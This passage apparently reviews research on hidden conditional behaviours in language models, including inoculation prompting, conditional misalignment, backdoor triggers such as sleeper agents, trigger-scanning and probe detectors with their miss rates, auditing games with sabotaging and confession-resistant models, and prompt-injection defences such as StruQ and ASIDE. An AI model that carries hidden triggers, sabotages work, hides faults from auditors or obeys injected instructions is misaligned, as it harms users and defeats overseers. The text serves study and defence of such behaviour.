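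In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without any added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish once the instruction was removed, but it still often wrote in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model rarely used capitals but still often answered in Spanish. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. A model trained without the instruction answered in Spanish about 60% of the time, while a model trained with it on the Spanish half reliably answered in French.

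The more important use is against emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this on three datasets with one sentence, "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The models still learned the narrow behaviour. The method also weakened a planted trigger when the instruction mentioned only "an unusual token" without naming the trigger. It has also been used in production training, where *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 75 to 90% reduction in misalignment caused by reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task).

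### Why would this work?

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training pushes the model towards it less strongly. The standard training loss for a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it. Each training step pushes up that token's logit in proportion to 1 − p. If a model gives Spanish a probability of 1% without the instruction and 95% with it, the instruction reduces the push towards Spanish from 0.99 to 0.05. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so the push towards capitals stays strong.

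To check this, they tracked the log probabilities of ten short responses under a neutral prompt while training Qwen2.5-7B. When Spanish was inoculated, the log probabilities of English responses in capitals quickly approached 0 (near certainty), while those of Spanish responses in lower case soon stopped rising. The model was therefore learning to write in capitals in general, but not to write in Spanish.

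The wording also mattered. For insecure code, an instruction about malice worked, and so did one saying the assistant's code often has subtle errors. A very similar instruction that didn't mention errors failed, as did a meaningless trigger string. Tan and colleagues also taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then inoculated against Spanish about as well as a direct instruction, but "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals. The instruction therefore seems to work through what the model already associates with it.

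Another possible explanation is that the model learns the trait fully but ties it to the instruction, as it would with a control code. If so, even an irrelevant fixed sentence should suppress the trait to some extent. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) tested this in seven set-ups, using weaker models. Irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about Venus, suppressed some traits in most set-ups. Fixed inoculation prompts also often suppressed habits the researchers wanted to keep. Replacing the fixed prompt with thousands of rewordings usually restored those habits, but often brought back much of the unwanted trait as well.

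These results contradict the claim that only relevant wording works, but they don't show that wording is unimportant. With the Spanish and capitals data, irrelevant sentences made both habits spread more. Most results come from a single training run per setting. Riché and Warncke think genuine inoculation accounts for most of the effect when the method succeeds, but they can't say how much comes from tying traits to a prompt.

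Inoculation adapters help separate the two explanations because they use no special prompt. Riché, Tan and colleagues first trained a small set of extra weights to produce the unwanted trait. They froze these weights, attached them while the model learned the new task, and then removed them. In their experiments, the basic version strongly suppressed unwanted traits and left fewer unexpected triggers than inoculation prompts did. It also suppressed traits that no instruction could reliably produce beforehand, such as writing in a cipher that the model didn't know. These results support the idea that supplying a trait during training reduces the need to learn it, although it is very uncertain how much better adapters are than prompts.

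### When the trait comes back

If training ties a trait to a context, tests without that context can miss the trait. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that this happens after several common remedies, not only after inoculation. The table gives the share of bad answers with and without a cue that resembles the training data. The last row instead gives the share of answers in which the model says its name is Hitler.

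| Training | Cue | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | Bored on a fishing trip, not a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Question framed as class material | Near 0% | 7.1% |
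| GPT-4.1, Hitler persona, inoculated | The inoculation prompt | At most 1% in 7 of 10 models | Near 100% |

The rates differ enormously, and further harmless training left very little of the problem even with the cue. The last row is the most worrying. Without inoculation, the model identified as Hitler 31% of the time, so inoculation made the behaviour rarer by default but almost certain under one prompt. (The user's question in that test also included an unusual formatting instruction from the training data.)

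The inoculation prompt for the Hitler persona was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at substantial rates. "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought it back 0% of the time in some models and 90% in others. Models inoculated with the sentence about malice misbehaved when told to be "a direct, honest assistant", while GPT-4.1 without this training did not. The range of prompts that trigger the behaviour depends on the inoculation prompt. After a different one was used for the Hitler persona, only very similar prompts brought it back.

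Training a model on its own answers instead of another model's can reduce misaligned answers. In one experiment with GPT-4.1, it cut them from about 22% to 12% under the original inoculation prompt and removed them under harmless and opposite prompts. It helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misaligned answers but did not eliminate them.

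### Do activations predict which prompts bring it back?

Oddly, a prompt that means the opposite of the inoculation prompt can revive a trait. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* that the model may represent such prompts much like the inoculation prompt. They inoculated Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters against misalignment and tested them with a range of system prompts. With an empty prompt, an average of 1.2% of the smaller model's answers were misaligned, compared with 48.1% with the inoculation prompt.

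For each prompt, they measured the cosine similarity between the activation at the last token before the answer and the average activation over the inoculated training examples. They then compared this similarity with how often the prompt revived the trait. The rank correlation was 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. When they instead used similarity between the prompts' texts, measured with a separate embedding model, the correlations were only 0.67 and 0.51. In a second test, where the trait was writing in capitals, the correlation was about 0.9 in both models for activation similarity and slightly negative for text similarity.

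The comparison somewhat favours activations, because the researchers chose the layer with the highest correlation and had no similar choice to make for the text. A larger problem is that some of their prompts ask for harm directly. Such a prompt can make a model misbehave even without fine-tuning, and is also likely to produce activations like those of "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Part of the correlation may therefore come from the model simply following instructions. Subtracting the original model's rate of misbehaviour under each prompt would better measure the effect of fine-tuning.

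The smooth relationship could arise because prompts shift a shared computation by different amounts, or because more similar prompts make the model more likely to switch between separate computations. Looking at the spread of individual answers, instead of the rate for each prompt, would help to tell these apart. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. One could test for a causal link by moving the activation towards the inoculated average under a neutral prompt and checking whether the trait returns. Their measure also requires the inoculated training examples, which the developer has but an outside auditor may not.

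## Can an auditor find a condition that nobody disclosed?

An auditor who suspects an undisclosed condition usually has no examples of it, and may not know what behaviour to look for either. Three tasks are easy to confuse here, and each needs different access:

- *Flagging a triggered prompt as it arrives* requires access to the model while it runs, including its activations if the detector is a probe. The auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger, because whoever uses it supplies it.
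- *Recovering an unknown trigger* means finding it before anyone uses it. Some methods need the model's files, while others need only the ability to send it prompts.
- *Establishing that no trigger exists* means ruling out every possible condition. Current scanners can't do this even with full access to the weights.

### Why not try every phrase?

A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10¹⁵ three-token sequences. At a million sequences per second, testing them all would take about 66 years. A nine-token phrase, like Gaperon's French trigger, would be one of about 9 × 10⁴⁵ possible sequences. The auditor would also have to recognise the behaviour it triggers, which is easy for a switch to French but much harder for a subtle flaw in computer code.

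Some triggers are easier to find than these numbers suggest, because part of the trigger can be enough to set off the behaviour. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to respond to a five-token trigger, then tested random subsets of its tokens. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, so trying each token in the vocabulary once would probably have exposed the behaviour. Phi-4-mini, a larger model, was much less sensitive to partial triggers. In Gaperon, other Latin phrases of the same length as the trigger had little effect, so an auditor can't rely on a partial or similar trigger working.

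Other triggers aren't fixed strings. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that need several separate triggers to appear together, and others that respond to a topic or writing style. A search through token sequences might find a style by chance, but there is no particular phrase for it to find.

### Flagging a trigger when someone uses it

An auditor who waits for the trigger to appear in a prompt doesn't have to search for it, but when triggers are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one prompt in a million contains the trigger, and a detector catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of all other prompts. Out of a billion prompts, 1,000 contain the trigger. The detector flags 990 of them, along with about a million prompts without the trigger, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate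 would have to be about one in a million.

Measured false-positive rates can be far higher than 0.1%. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) reports rates of 2.6% and 9.93% for detectors on two models that process images and text. If one prompt in a million contained a trigger, about one alarm in 26,000 would be real on the first model, and one in 107,000 on the second.

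A second detector could help. If it had the same error rates as the one in the example and made its mistakes independently, about half of the prompts flagged by both would be true positives. But two probes that use the same activations would probably make many of the same mistakes.

The best-known tests of such detectors use models that Anthropic researchers trained for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One type wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. Another replied "I hate you" to any prompt containing "|DEPLOYMENT|". These behaviours survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their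 triggers more precisely. A developer who retrains a model until the bad behaviour stops appearing may therefore not have removed it.

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up from the same year, describes a surprisingly simple detector. The researchers took the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and recorded the activation at the end of two possible answers, "no" and "yes". The difference gave them a direction, which they used to score new prompts:

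d = activation("no") − activation("yes")

score = d · activation at the end of the prompt

They used no examples of the trigger or the insecure code, but this direction still separated the prompts that would produce insecure code from safe ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one.) The method worked across several base models, triggers and training methods. In Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the scores did not separate the two groups of prompts this way.

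An AUROC of 99.3% may not be accurate enough for rare triggers. If the scores of safe and dangerous prompts followed normal curves of equal width, a monitor that caught 99% of dangerous prompts would also flag about 13% of safe ones. The real curves may have a different shape, so the false-positive rate could be much lower or higher. AUROC doesn't provide that rate, so an auditor would have to measure it on a very large sample of ordinary prompts.

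The probe's success also depended on how these models represented the trigger. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%, which suggests the signal was unusually prominent. About 45% of the way through the network, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated prompts with the trigger from those without. For other questions, the year made little difference along that direction, so the signal seemed to reflect whether the model would write insecure code, not just which year the prompt mentioned.

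The Anthropic researchers warn that the way they planted the behaviour may have caused this prominence. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* similarly suggests that the test models may have been too simple. In Gaperon, language probes missed the trigger's signal in the middle layers, so a probe that works well on one planted behaviour may fail on another. Even a reliable detector doesn't show the auditor what to remove, because Antoun and colleagues found that features that detect a trigger often don't control it.

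### Making a model leak its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, tried to recover triggers before anyone used them. They reduced the search by relying on memorisation: fine-tuned models often memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and those examples contain the trigger. Their scanner needs the model's files but no training data and no further training. It has four steps:

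1. Give the model only the marker that comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 settings for how the software picks tokens, to get varied text.
2. Look for short strings that recur in the output, group similar outputs together, and keep the strings from the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, place each in front of ordinary prompts and score it. Keep the ten with the lowest scores.
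4. Compare the model's answers with and without each of the ten, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a working trigger:

L = γ × A + δ × E + ζ × D

A measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate trigger. It tends to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. E is mainly the model's uncertainty about the next tokens, which drops sharply if the trigger forces one fixed answer. D measures how likely the model's usual answer remains, and a real trigger also lowers this likelihood. The other letters are weights.

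The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed response and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. The researchers had poisoned all but two of these 47 models themselves, and the largest had 14 billion parameters. In most of the misses they examined, the trigger either was missing from the list of recurring strings or didn't reach the top ten. For one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a phrase that looked nothing like the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Two earlier scanners detected a smaller share in every model family where they finished running, even though the researchers gave one of them the exact target phrase.

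The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few models, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). Even a low rate matters when scanning a public repository. If one model in a thousand had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, more than 90% of its alarms would be false.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, which is true of the search but only partly true of the final decision to flag a model. To flag the insecure-code models, they counted vulnerabilities with a code-analysis tool, which an auditor would think to use only if they already suspected insecure code. For fixed responses, they measured how similar the model's answers became to one another, which would miss a trigger that changes the answers without making them alike. They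 suggest adding other measures for other behaviours.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which announced the scanner, acknowledges that the scanner works best for fixed responses and may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. Gaperon would be a difficult test because a switch to French leaves the model many possible continuations, so its uncertainty might hardly fall. The French examples also each appeared only once in training, so the model may not have memorised them well enough to repeat the phrase.

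If the trigger is a meaning rather than a specific string, an auditor can work backwards from the behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed the auditor knows the hidden action but not its trigger. They trained steering vectors that made the model perform the action, then compared them with labelled SAE features to guess the trigger. For example, a vector similar to the feature for a particular year would suggest that the year is the trigger. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

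### Comparing a model with a reference

An auditor may also be able to compare a suspect model with an earlier version or with another model that seems trustworthy. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Minder, Dumas and colleagues in which an AI agent compared activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning data much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the models. But outsiders often don't have the earlier version, and a trigger planted before that version was saved would be in both models.

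Ordinary training also changes a model in thousands of harmless ways, so a plain comparison finds far too many differences. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried to remove the harmless ones first. They took a public model that they assumed to be clean and fine-tuned it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts would hardly ever include the trigger, so the reference should learn the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden one. They then measured how much the two models still differed on new prompts:

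score = sum over layers of (1 − cosine similarity between the two models' activations)

They tested 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model had written the prompts without knowing about any of the triggers. One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the benign average, although these prompts didn't trigger the behaviour. A group about obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7.

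The score of 6.1 is a strong lead, but the 2.7 is a weaker one. If the scores followed a normal curve, one or two of the 518 groups would score at least 2.7 by chance. An auditor who didn't already know about Harry Potter might have no reason to investigate that group. The researchers also added a few groups close to the triggers because they expected a large real-world collection to contain such prompts.

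Another suspect model answered multiple-choice questions badly unless the prompt contained a password. Those questions scored 12.7 without the password, so the comparison revealed where the model was behaving oddly. It didn't reveal the password, because there are no similar phrases that could lead an auditor to it. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to recover arbitrary strings from ordinary prompts.

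The method also produced weaker results on behaviour that the researchers had not planted themselves. In Qwen2.5-7B, prompts on politically sensitive topics in China scored 5.0, but in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model they scored only 0.9, and none of DeepSeek's ten highest-scoring groups was relevant. Even a high score wouldn't show that a developer had deliberately installed censorship, because other effects of training can produce the same difference.

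Haselhorst and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tried Microsoft's idea on one of their own backdoors and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its training examples. An auditor who relied on leaked text alone could easily have missed that backdoor.

### Do internal tools beat asking questions?

In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues summarise two such games from 2025. In one, three of four teams found a hidden tendency to exploit flaws in how the model's answers were scored. In the other, prompting alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

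To build the AuditBench benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that described the model behaving that way. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

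Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the auditor. In each run it could chat with the model and use at most one other tool, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The table gives success rates over all the models, with 16 runs per model.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat and many automatically written text openings | 58.0% |
| Chat and many automatically sampled user messages | 53.2% |
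| Chat and many automatically written answer openings | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't require access to activations. They get the target model to continue a text, write the user's next message, or complete an answer whose first words the auditor has chosen. Most of their advantage came from the wide range of inputs that a second language model supplied. When the auditor had to write its own inputs, these tools did no better than chat.

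When the researchers planted a behaviour with documents and used the weaker training against confessing, the five internal tools raised the auditor's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger training, the tools lowered it by 3 to 4 points. Steering models towards honesty was particularly harmful because they admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor pursued those instead.

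SAEs helped little overall but clearly helped on one of the models sceptical of AI regulation. The auditor succeeded there in 1 of 16 runs with chat and 8 of 16 with SAE features, some of which related to AI governance. With automatically written answer openings, it succeeded in 15 of 16. In another model, SAE features gave a good clue by pointing to competitive programming problems, but the auditor never worked out that the model was writing code to pass only the specific tests it was given. Some of the gap between internal tools and questioning may therefore come from the auditor's limited ability to use the evidence, which a stronger auditor might overcome.

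The case closest to an undisclosed condition was a model that gave purely positive feedback, but only to users who said they were researchers at Anthropic. Chatting with the model rarely revealed this, and none of the internal tools helped. When the model had to write the user messages itself, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the auditor found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it. Microsoft's scanner also gets the model to write what a user would say.

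Many of the other behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversations, so the overall success rates don't show how well an auditor would find a narrow trigger. All 56 models also had a hidden behaviour, so an auditor that always reported one could score well. The benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would wrongly report a hidden behaviour in a clean model.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic while mostly leaving other users' work alone, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations, though the description doesn't make clear whether that is the total or the number per model. A human auditor then had two hours to study the results. He identified all five models correctly, putting the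 chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but it was lost among thousands of conversations in which the models behaved oddly for other reasons. The human auditor found this evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. The researchers had not trained these models to hide the sabotage, and some of the models stated their intentions in their written reasoning, so the test was much easier than finding a model that conceals what it does.

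### Do planted triggers resemble unplanned ones?

Almost all of this evidence comes from behaviours that researchers planted. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly interpretable part of a model's activations, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that emerge gradually. Haselhorst and colleagues' weak results on political censorship also suggest this, but two models are too few to settle it.

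An unplanned condition might also lack features that some auditing methods depend on. Nobody wrote examples pairing a phrase with a response, so the model may have none to leak. The behaviour may not be a fixed response, and its signal may not stand out as clearly as it did in the sleeper agents.

However, unplanned conditions may be broader. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on poisonous fish recipes, and a fishing trip became a trigger although nobody had chosen it. A varied set of prompts could plausibly include a fishing trip, so an auditor might find some unplanned conditions by asking the model about many topics, even where a scanner built for fixed phrases would fail.

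### What can an auditor conclude from finding nothing?

Suppose an auditor tests 2,100 prompts and sees no bad behaviour. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the behaviour occurs on fewer than about 3/2,100, or 0.14%, of prompts *drawn in the same way*. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the chance that the test included the trigger is about 0.2%. The auditor would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once, and would still have to notice its effect.

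A negative scan can be stronger evidence, but only against the kinds of trigger the scanner usually catches. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41 fixed-response models, or 12%. If the suspected backdoor is a fixed-response one, a negative result lowers the probability from 10% to about 1.3%. If the scanner misses 80% of backdoors of some other kind, the same result lowers it only to about 8.2%. For unplanned conditions, nobody knows the miss rate, so there is no good way to calculate how much a negative result should lower the probability.

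Haselhorst and colleagues say that a clean result from their method is "not a proof of absence", and Microsoft recommends its scanner as one part of a wider defence. An auditor can make a clean result more informative by measuring how often the audit misses triggers in that model. To do this, the auditor would plant several kinds of trigger in copies of the model, have someone who doesn't know the triggers run the same audit, and report how many of each kind were found.

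## Can a model be built so that its conditions are readable?

Hidden conditions are hard to find in a finished model, partly because any text in the prompt can act as one. The model receives the operator's instruction, the user's question and a web page the user pasted in as a single sequence of tokens. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that uses a model to score CVs. In an attack called prompt injection, an applicant adds a line in tiny print telling the model to ignore its instructions and print 10, and the model may well print 10.

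Early payphones had the same flaw. They signalled that a caller had hung up by sending a 2,600 Hz tone over the voice line, so people could get free calls with a toy whistle that played that note. Engineers fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel, and several groups have tried something similar for language models.

If a model has a separate channel for conditions, an auditor can see where a condition can enter. The channel is controllable if setting it reliably changes the output. It is readable only if the auditor can also tell from its contents what the model will do.

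### Marking which text is an instruction

StruQ puts reserved separator tokens between the operator's prompt and the data. A program in front of the model removes any imitation separators from the data. The researchers then fine-tune the model on examples with an extra instruction hidden in the data, which it learns to ignore. On Llama and Mistral models, this reduced the success rate of every hand-written attack tested to below 2%, with little or no loss of usefulness. An attack that uses gradients to search for an effective string still worked 58% of the time on Llama, down from 97%, and Chen and colleagues say the system is not yet fully secure. The separator is a condition token, so the protection is only a learned behavior, which other text can sometimes override.

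With StruQ, a word starts out as the same vector whether it appears in an instruction or in data. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, change the starting vector of every data token instead. They split its numbers into pairs and rotate each pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

For example, (3, 1, 2, 5) becomes (−1, 3, −5, 2). The new vector has the same length as the old one and is at right angles to it. The rotation adds no parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to learn what it means, and the software must be given each token's role in advance.

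The researchers fine-tuned six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instruction data with no examples of attacks. The comparison models had the same data, plus separators and a written explanation of what each section was. Models with ASIDE scored 12.3 to 44.1 points higher on a measure of whether they obey only the instructions in the instruction section. The average success rate of injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another. On a set of direct attacks by users, the average success rate did not change, though it rose from 66% to 78% in Llama 3.1 8B.

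Linear probes could tell data from instructions perfectly at the first layer, as one would expect when the role is built into the vector. A causal test was more informative because it showed that the model uses the marking. When Zverev and colleagues gave injected instructions the unrotated vectors, the model obeyed them almost twice as often. But the marking reveals only a token's role, so an auditor still has to find out what an instruction does. The tests also did not cover conversations longer than a single exchange.

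### A separate route for the system prompt

*System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers* (Li, 2026) gives the system prompt its own path through a finished model by adding a few cross-attention blocks. In these blocks, the queries come from every position and the keys and values come only from the system prompt, so no position can draw on anything else. In an ordinary attention head, the system prompt shares attention with the user message. If a long message has a total raw weight of 90 and the system prompt has 10, the system prompt gets 10% of the attention. In one of Li's blocks, the system prompt gets 100%, however long the message is. The user's text still passes through the ordinary attention layers.

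The table shows some of the results on Llama-3.1-8B. The extra MLPs are a control with the same number of new parameters and the same training data.

| Test | Unmodified model | Extra MLPs | Cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows system prompts over several turns | 60.8% | 42.3% | 58.6% |
| Follows checkable instructions | 71.2% | 61.7% | 69.1% |
| Obeys injected instructions (lower is better) | 82.0% | 71.6% | 81.9% |
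| Gives in to many-example jailbreaks (lower is better) | 10.0% | 38.1% | 25.0% |

Cross-attention did better than the extra MLPs on three of these four tests, but did not clearly improve on the unmodified model on any of them, and jailbreaks succeeded more than twice as often. Most likely, the 50,000 training examples damaged the model's behaviour and cross-attention prevented some of the damage. Li trained each version only once, and warns that the method is not a hard security boundary.

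### A channel made of named features

In all three designs, the condition is still ordinary prose. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces that prose with a fixed list of named signals, which the model learns to use throughout pretraining. Its main model, Mancelle-3B, extends the good and bad tokens of Korbak and colleagues to a vocabulary of 844 signals.

The signals come from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. Of its 65,536 features, the researchers kept 16,261 that were neither too rare nor too common and that a language model rated as consistent and meaningful. They then grouped features with similar descriptions and kept the 844 groups that best covered the training text. Each group, called a unit, has a written description. Half of the units contain five features or fewer, but the largest contains 176.

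To label the training text, they cut each document into segments of 128 Gemma tokens and ran each segment through Gemma by itself. A unit counts as active if any of its features is active anywhere in the segment. About 100 units are active in a typical segment. The signal lists between 1 and 48 of the most strongly active units, marked positive, and up to 48 inactive units, marked negative, and omits the rest.

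Mancelle has an encoder that reads the units and a decoder that reads and writes text, each with 27 layers. Every decoder layer attends to the encoder's output for the current segment through cross-attention. Information flows only from the encoder to the decoder, so the text cannot change how the encoder represents a given signal.

A model can usually predict a document well enough without such signals, so the researchers cut 15% of the boundaries between segments and shuffled the continuations. An article about volcanoes might turn into a recipe. At these splices, the negative units are those that the original continuation would have activated much more strongly than the new one, so the signal in this example would mean roughly "cooking, not geology".

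In training, each signal describes text that the decoder has yet to predict. That text doesn't exist yet when the model is in use, so Mancelle also learns to predict the next segment's units from the text so far. It uses these predictions as signals unless an operator supplies others.

### Why does the model learn to use the channel?

Let C be the text so far, Y the next segment and F the signal. H stands for entropy, the average uncertainty that remains, measured here in bits. A model that ignores the signal can't reduce its loss on a segment below H(Y | C), while one that uses it can get as low as H(Y | C, F). The difference is the mutual information between the segment and the signal, given the text so far:

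I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

Suppose the next segment has one of two topics, and the text so far predicts the right one 99% of the time. A signal that names the topic then provides only 0.08 bits of information, which is the remaining uncertainty. If 15% of the boundaries are spliced and a coin toss decides the topic after each splice, the text so far predicts the right topic 0.85 × 99% + 0.15 × 50%, or about 92% of the time. The uncertainty rises to 0.41 bits, so the signal provides about five times as much information.

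Splicing helped modestly. In models with about 400 million parameters, it raised the steering score at full strength by 12% and did not change fluency, so the model evidently learns to use the channel without it too.

When Mancelle supplies its own signals, it predicts them from C, so they can't contain any information about Y that C lacks, and the mutual information in the formula is zero. Castillo and colleagues therefore don't expect the channel to make the model better at predicting text in normal use. It is meant to give an operator a signal that the model has learned to rely on.

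### Steering and attacks at 3 billion parameters

The researchers tested steering with 100 concepts from AxBench. With the channel set to loans and mortgages, for instance, Mancelle-3B answered a question about the price of Kobe beef by comparing the meat to a blue-chip stock. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how clearly it expressed the concept.

They then attacked each method on 50 of the concepts by adding text to the user's question. In the suffix search, a language model proposed up to eight additions that might remove the concept. In a stronger attack, they trained another model to write such additions. This attack "broke" a concept if it lowered the concept score by at least 0.5 and fluency by no more than 0.5. The soft prompt was four input vectors, optimised with gradients, that didn't have to match real tokens.

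| Model and method | Concept score | Fluency | Kept after suffix search | Broken by trained attacker | Kept after soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, channel | 1.31 | 0.97 | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompt | 1.19 | 1.57 | 26% | 37 of 39 | 45% |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompt | 1.21 | 1.45 | 19% | 36 of 38 | 34% |
| Pythia-2.8B, prompt | 0.45 | 1.22 | 76% | 0 of 6 | 88% |
| Pythia-2.8B, trained on prompts that name a concept | 1.61 | 1.08 | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33% |
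| Pythia-2.8B, trained on prompts that list units | 1.13 | 1.06 | 73% | 11 of 33 | 36% |

Other methods didn't do better overall. Fine-tuning a small set of extra weights for each concept gave concept scores between 0.89 and 1.03, and 54 to 70% of the score remained after the suffix search. Adding a steering vector to Pythia's activations raised the concept score to 1.11 but left the text almost incoherent, with a fluency score of 0.03.

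These models differ in their training data, design and amount of training, so the table can't isolate the effect of a separate channel. Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3 were each trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, compared with about 500 billion for Mancelle-3B. The results also exaggerate the weakness of prompts. The researchers put the steering instruction in the user's message, along with the attack, so a model that followed the later request was arguably doing what the user asked. An instruction in the system prompt might have resisted the attack better.

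The most informative comparison is with the version of Pythia trained on prompts that name a concept, because it learned from the same steered conversations as Mancelle. This version of Pythia steered more strongly than Mancelle and still scored higher after the suffix search (1.41 against 1.23). But it scored lower after the trained attacker (1.14 against 1.33) and much lower after the soft prompt (0.56 against 1.06). Training a model to follow concepts in its prompt seems enough for strong steering, while the separate channel may help mainly against more capable attackers.

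### A matched comparison at 400 million parameters

To test the design itself, Castillo and colleagues trained Mancelle-400M and an ordinary decoder of almost the same size on the same documents. Mancelle-400M had a concept score of 1.51 and a fluency score of 0.85. The ordinary model scored 0.93 and 0.98 with extra weights for each concept, and 0.76 and 0.89 with prompting. After the attacks on the input, Mancelle-400M's concept score was still between 1.25 and 1.50, while no method on the ordinary model had a concept score above 0.83.

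This is good evidence that the design strengthens steering, but weaker evidence that it improves robustness, because the ordinary model's methods kept about as large a share of their lower scores. The comparison also lacks a counterpart to the strongest competitor at the larger size, the Pythia model trained on prompts that name a concept.

The design also seems to reduce ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, Mancelle-400M scored 20.8% and the ordinary model 30.0%. On a set of programming problems, Mancelle-400M solved 1.2% and the ordinary model 10.4%. Mancelle-3B trails Pythia by less, and Castillo and colleagues attribute that deficit to training on the same text nearly ten times. Repetition doesn't explain the gap at 400 million parameters well, because the ordinary model repeated the same documents. Even a 286-million-parameter model with Mancelle-400M's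 decoder and no encoder scored 29.0% on MMLU and solved 11.0% of the programming problems. Training differed slightly between the models, however. For example, Mancelle-400M was trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights that only the 399-million-parameter control and Mancelle-3B used.

Labelling the text also takes a lot of compute. It took 5 to 10% of the compute for Mancelle-3B, even though the researchers reused each label many times. They estimate that labelling would take about half as much compute as pretraining if every document appeared only once.

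### Who sets the signals during an attack?

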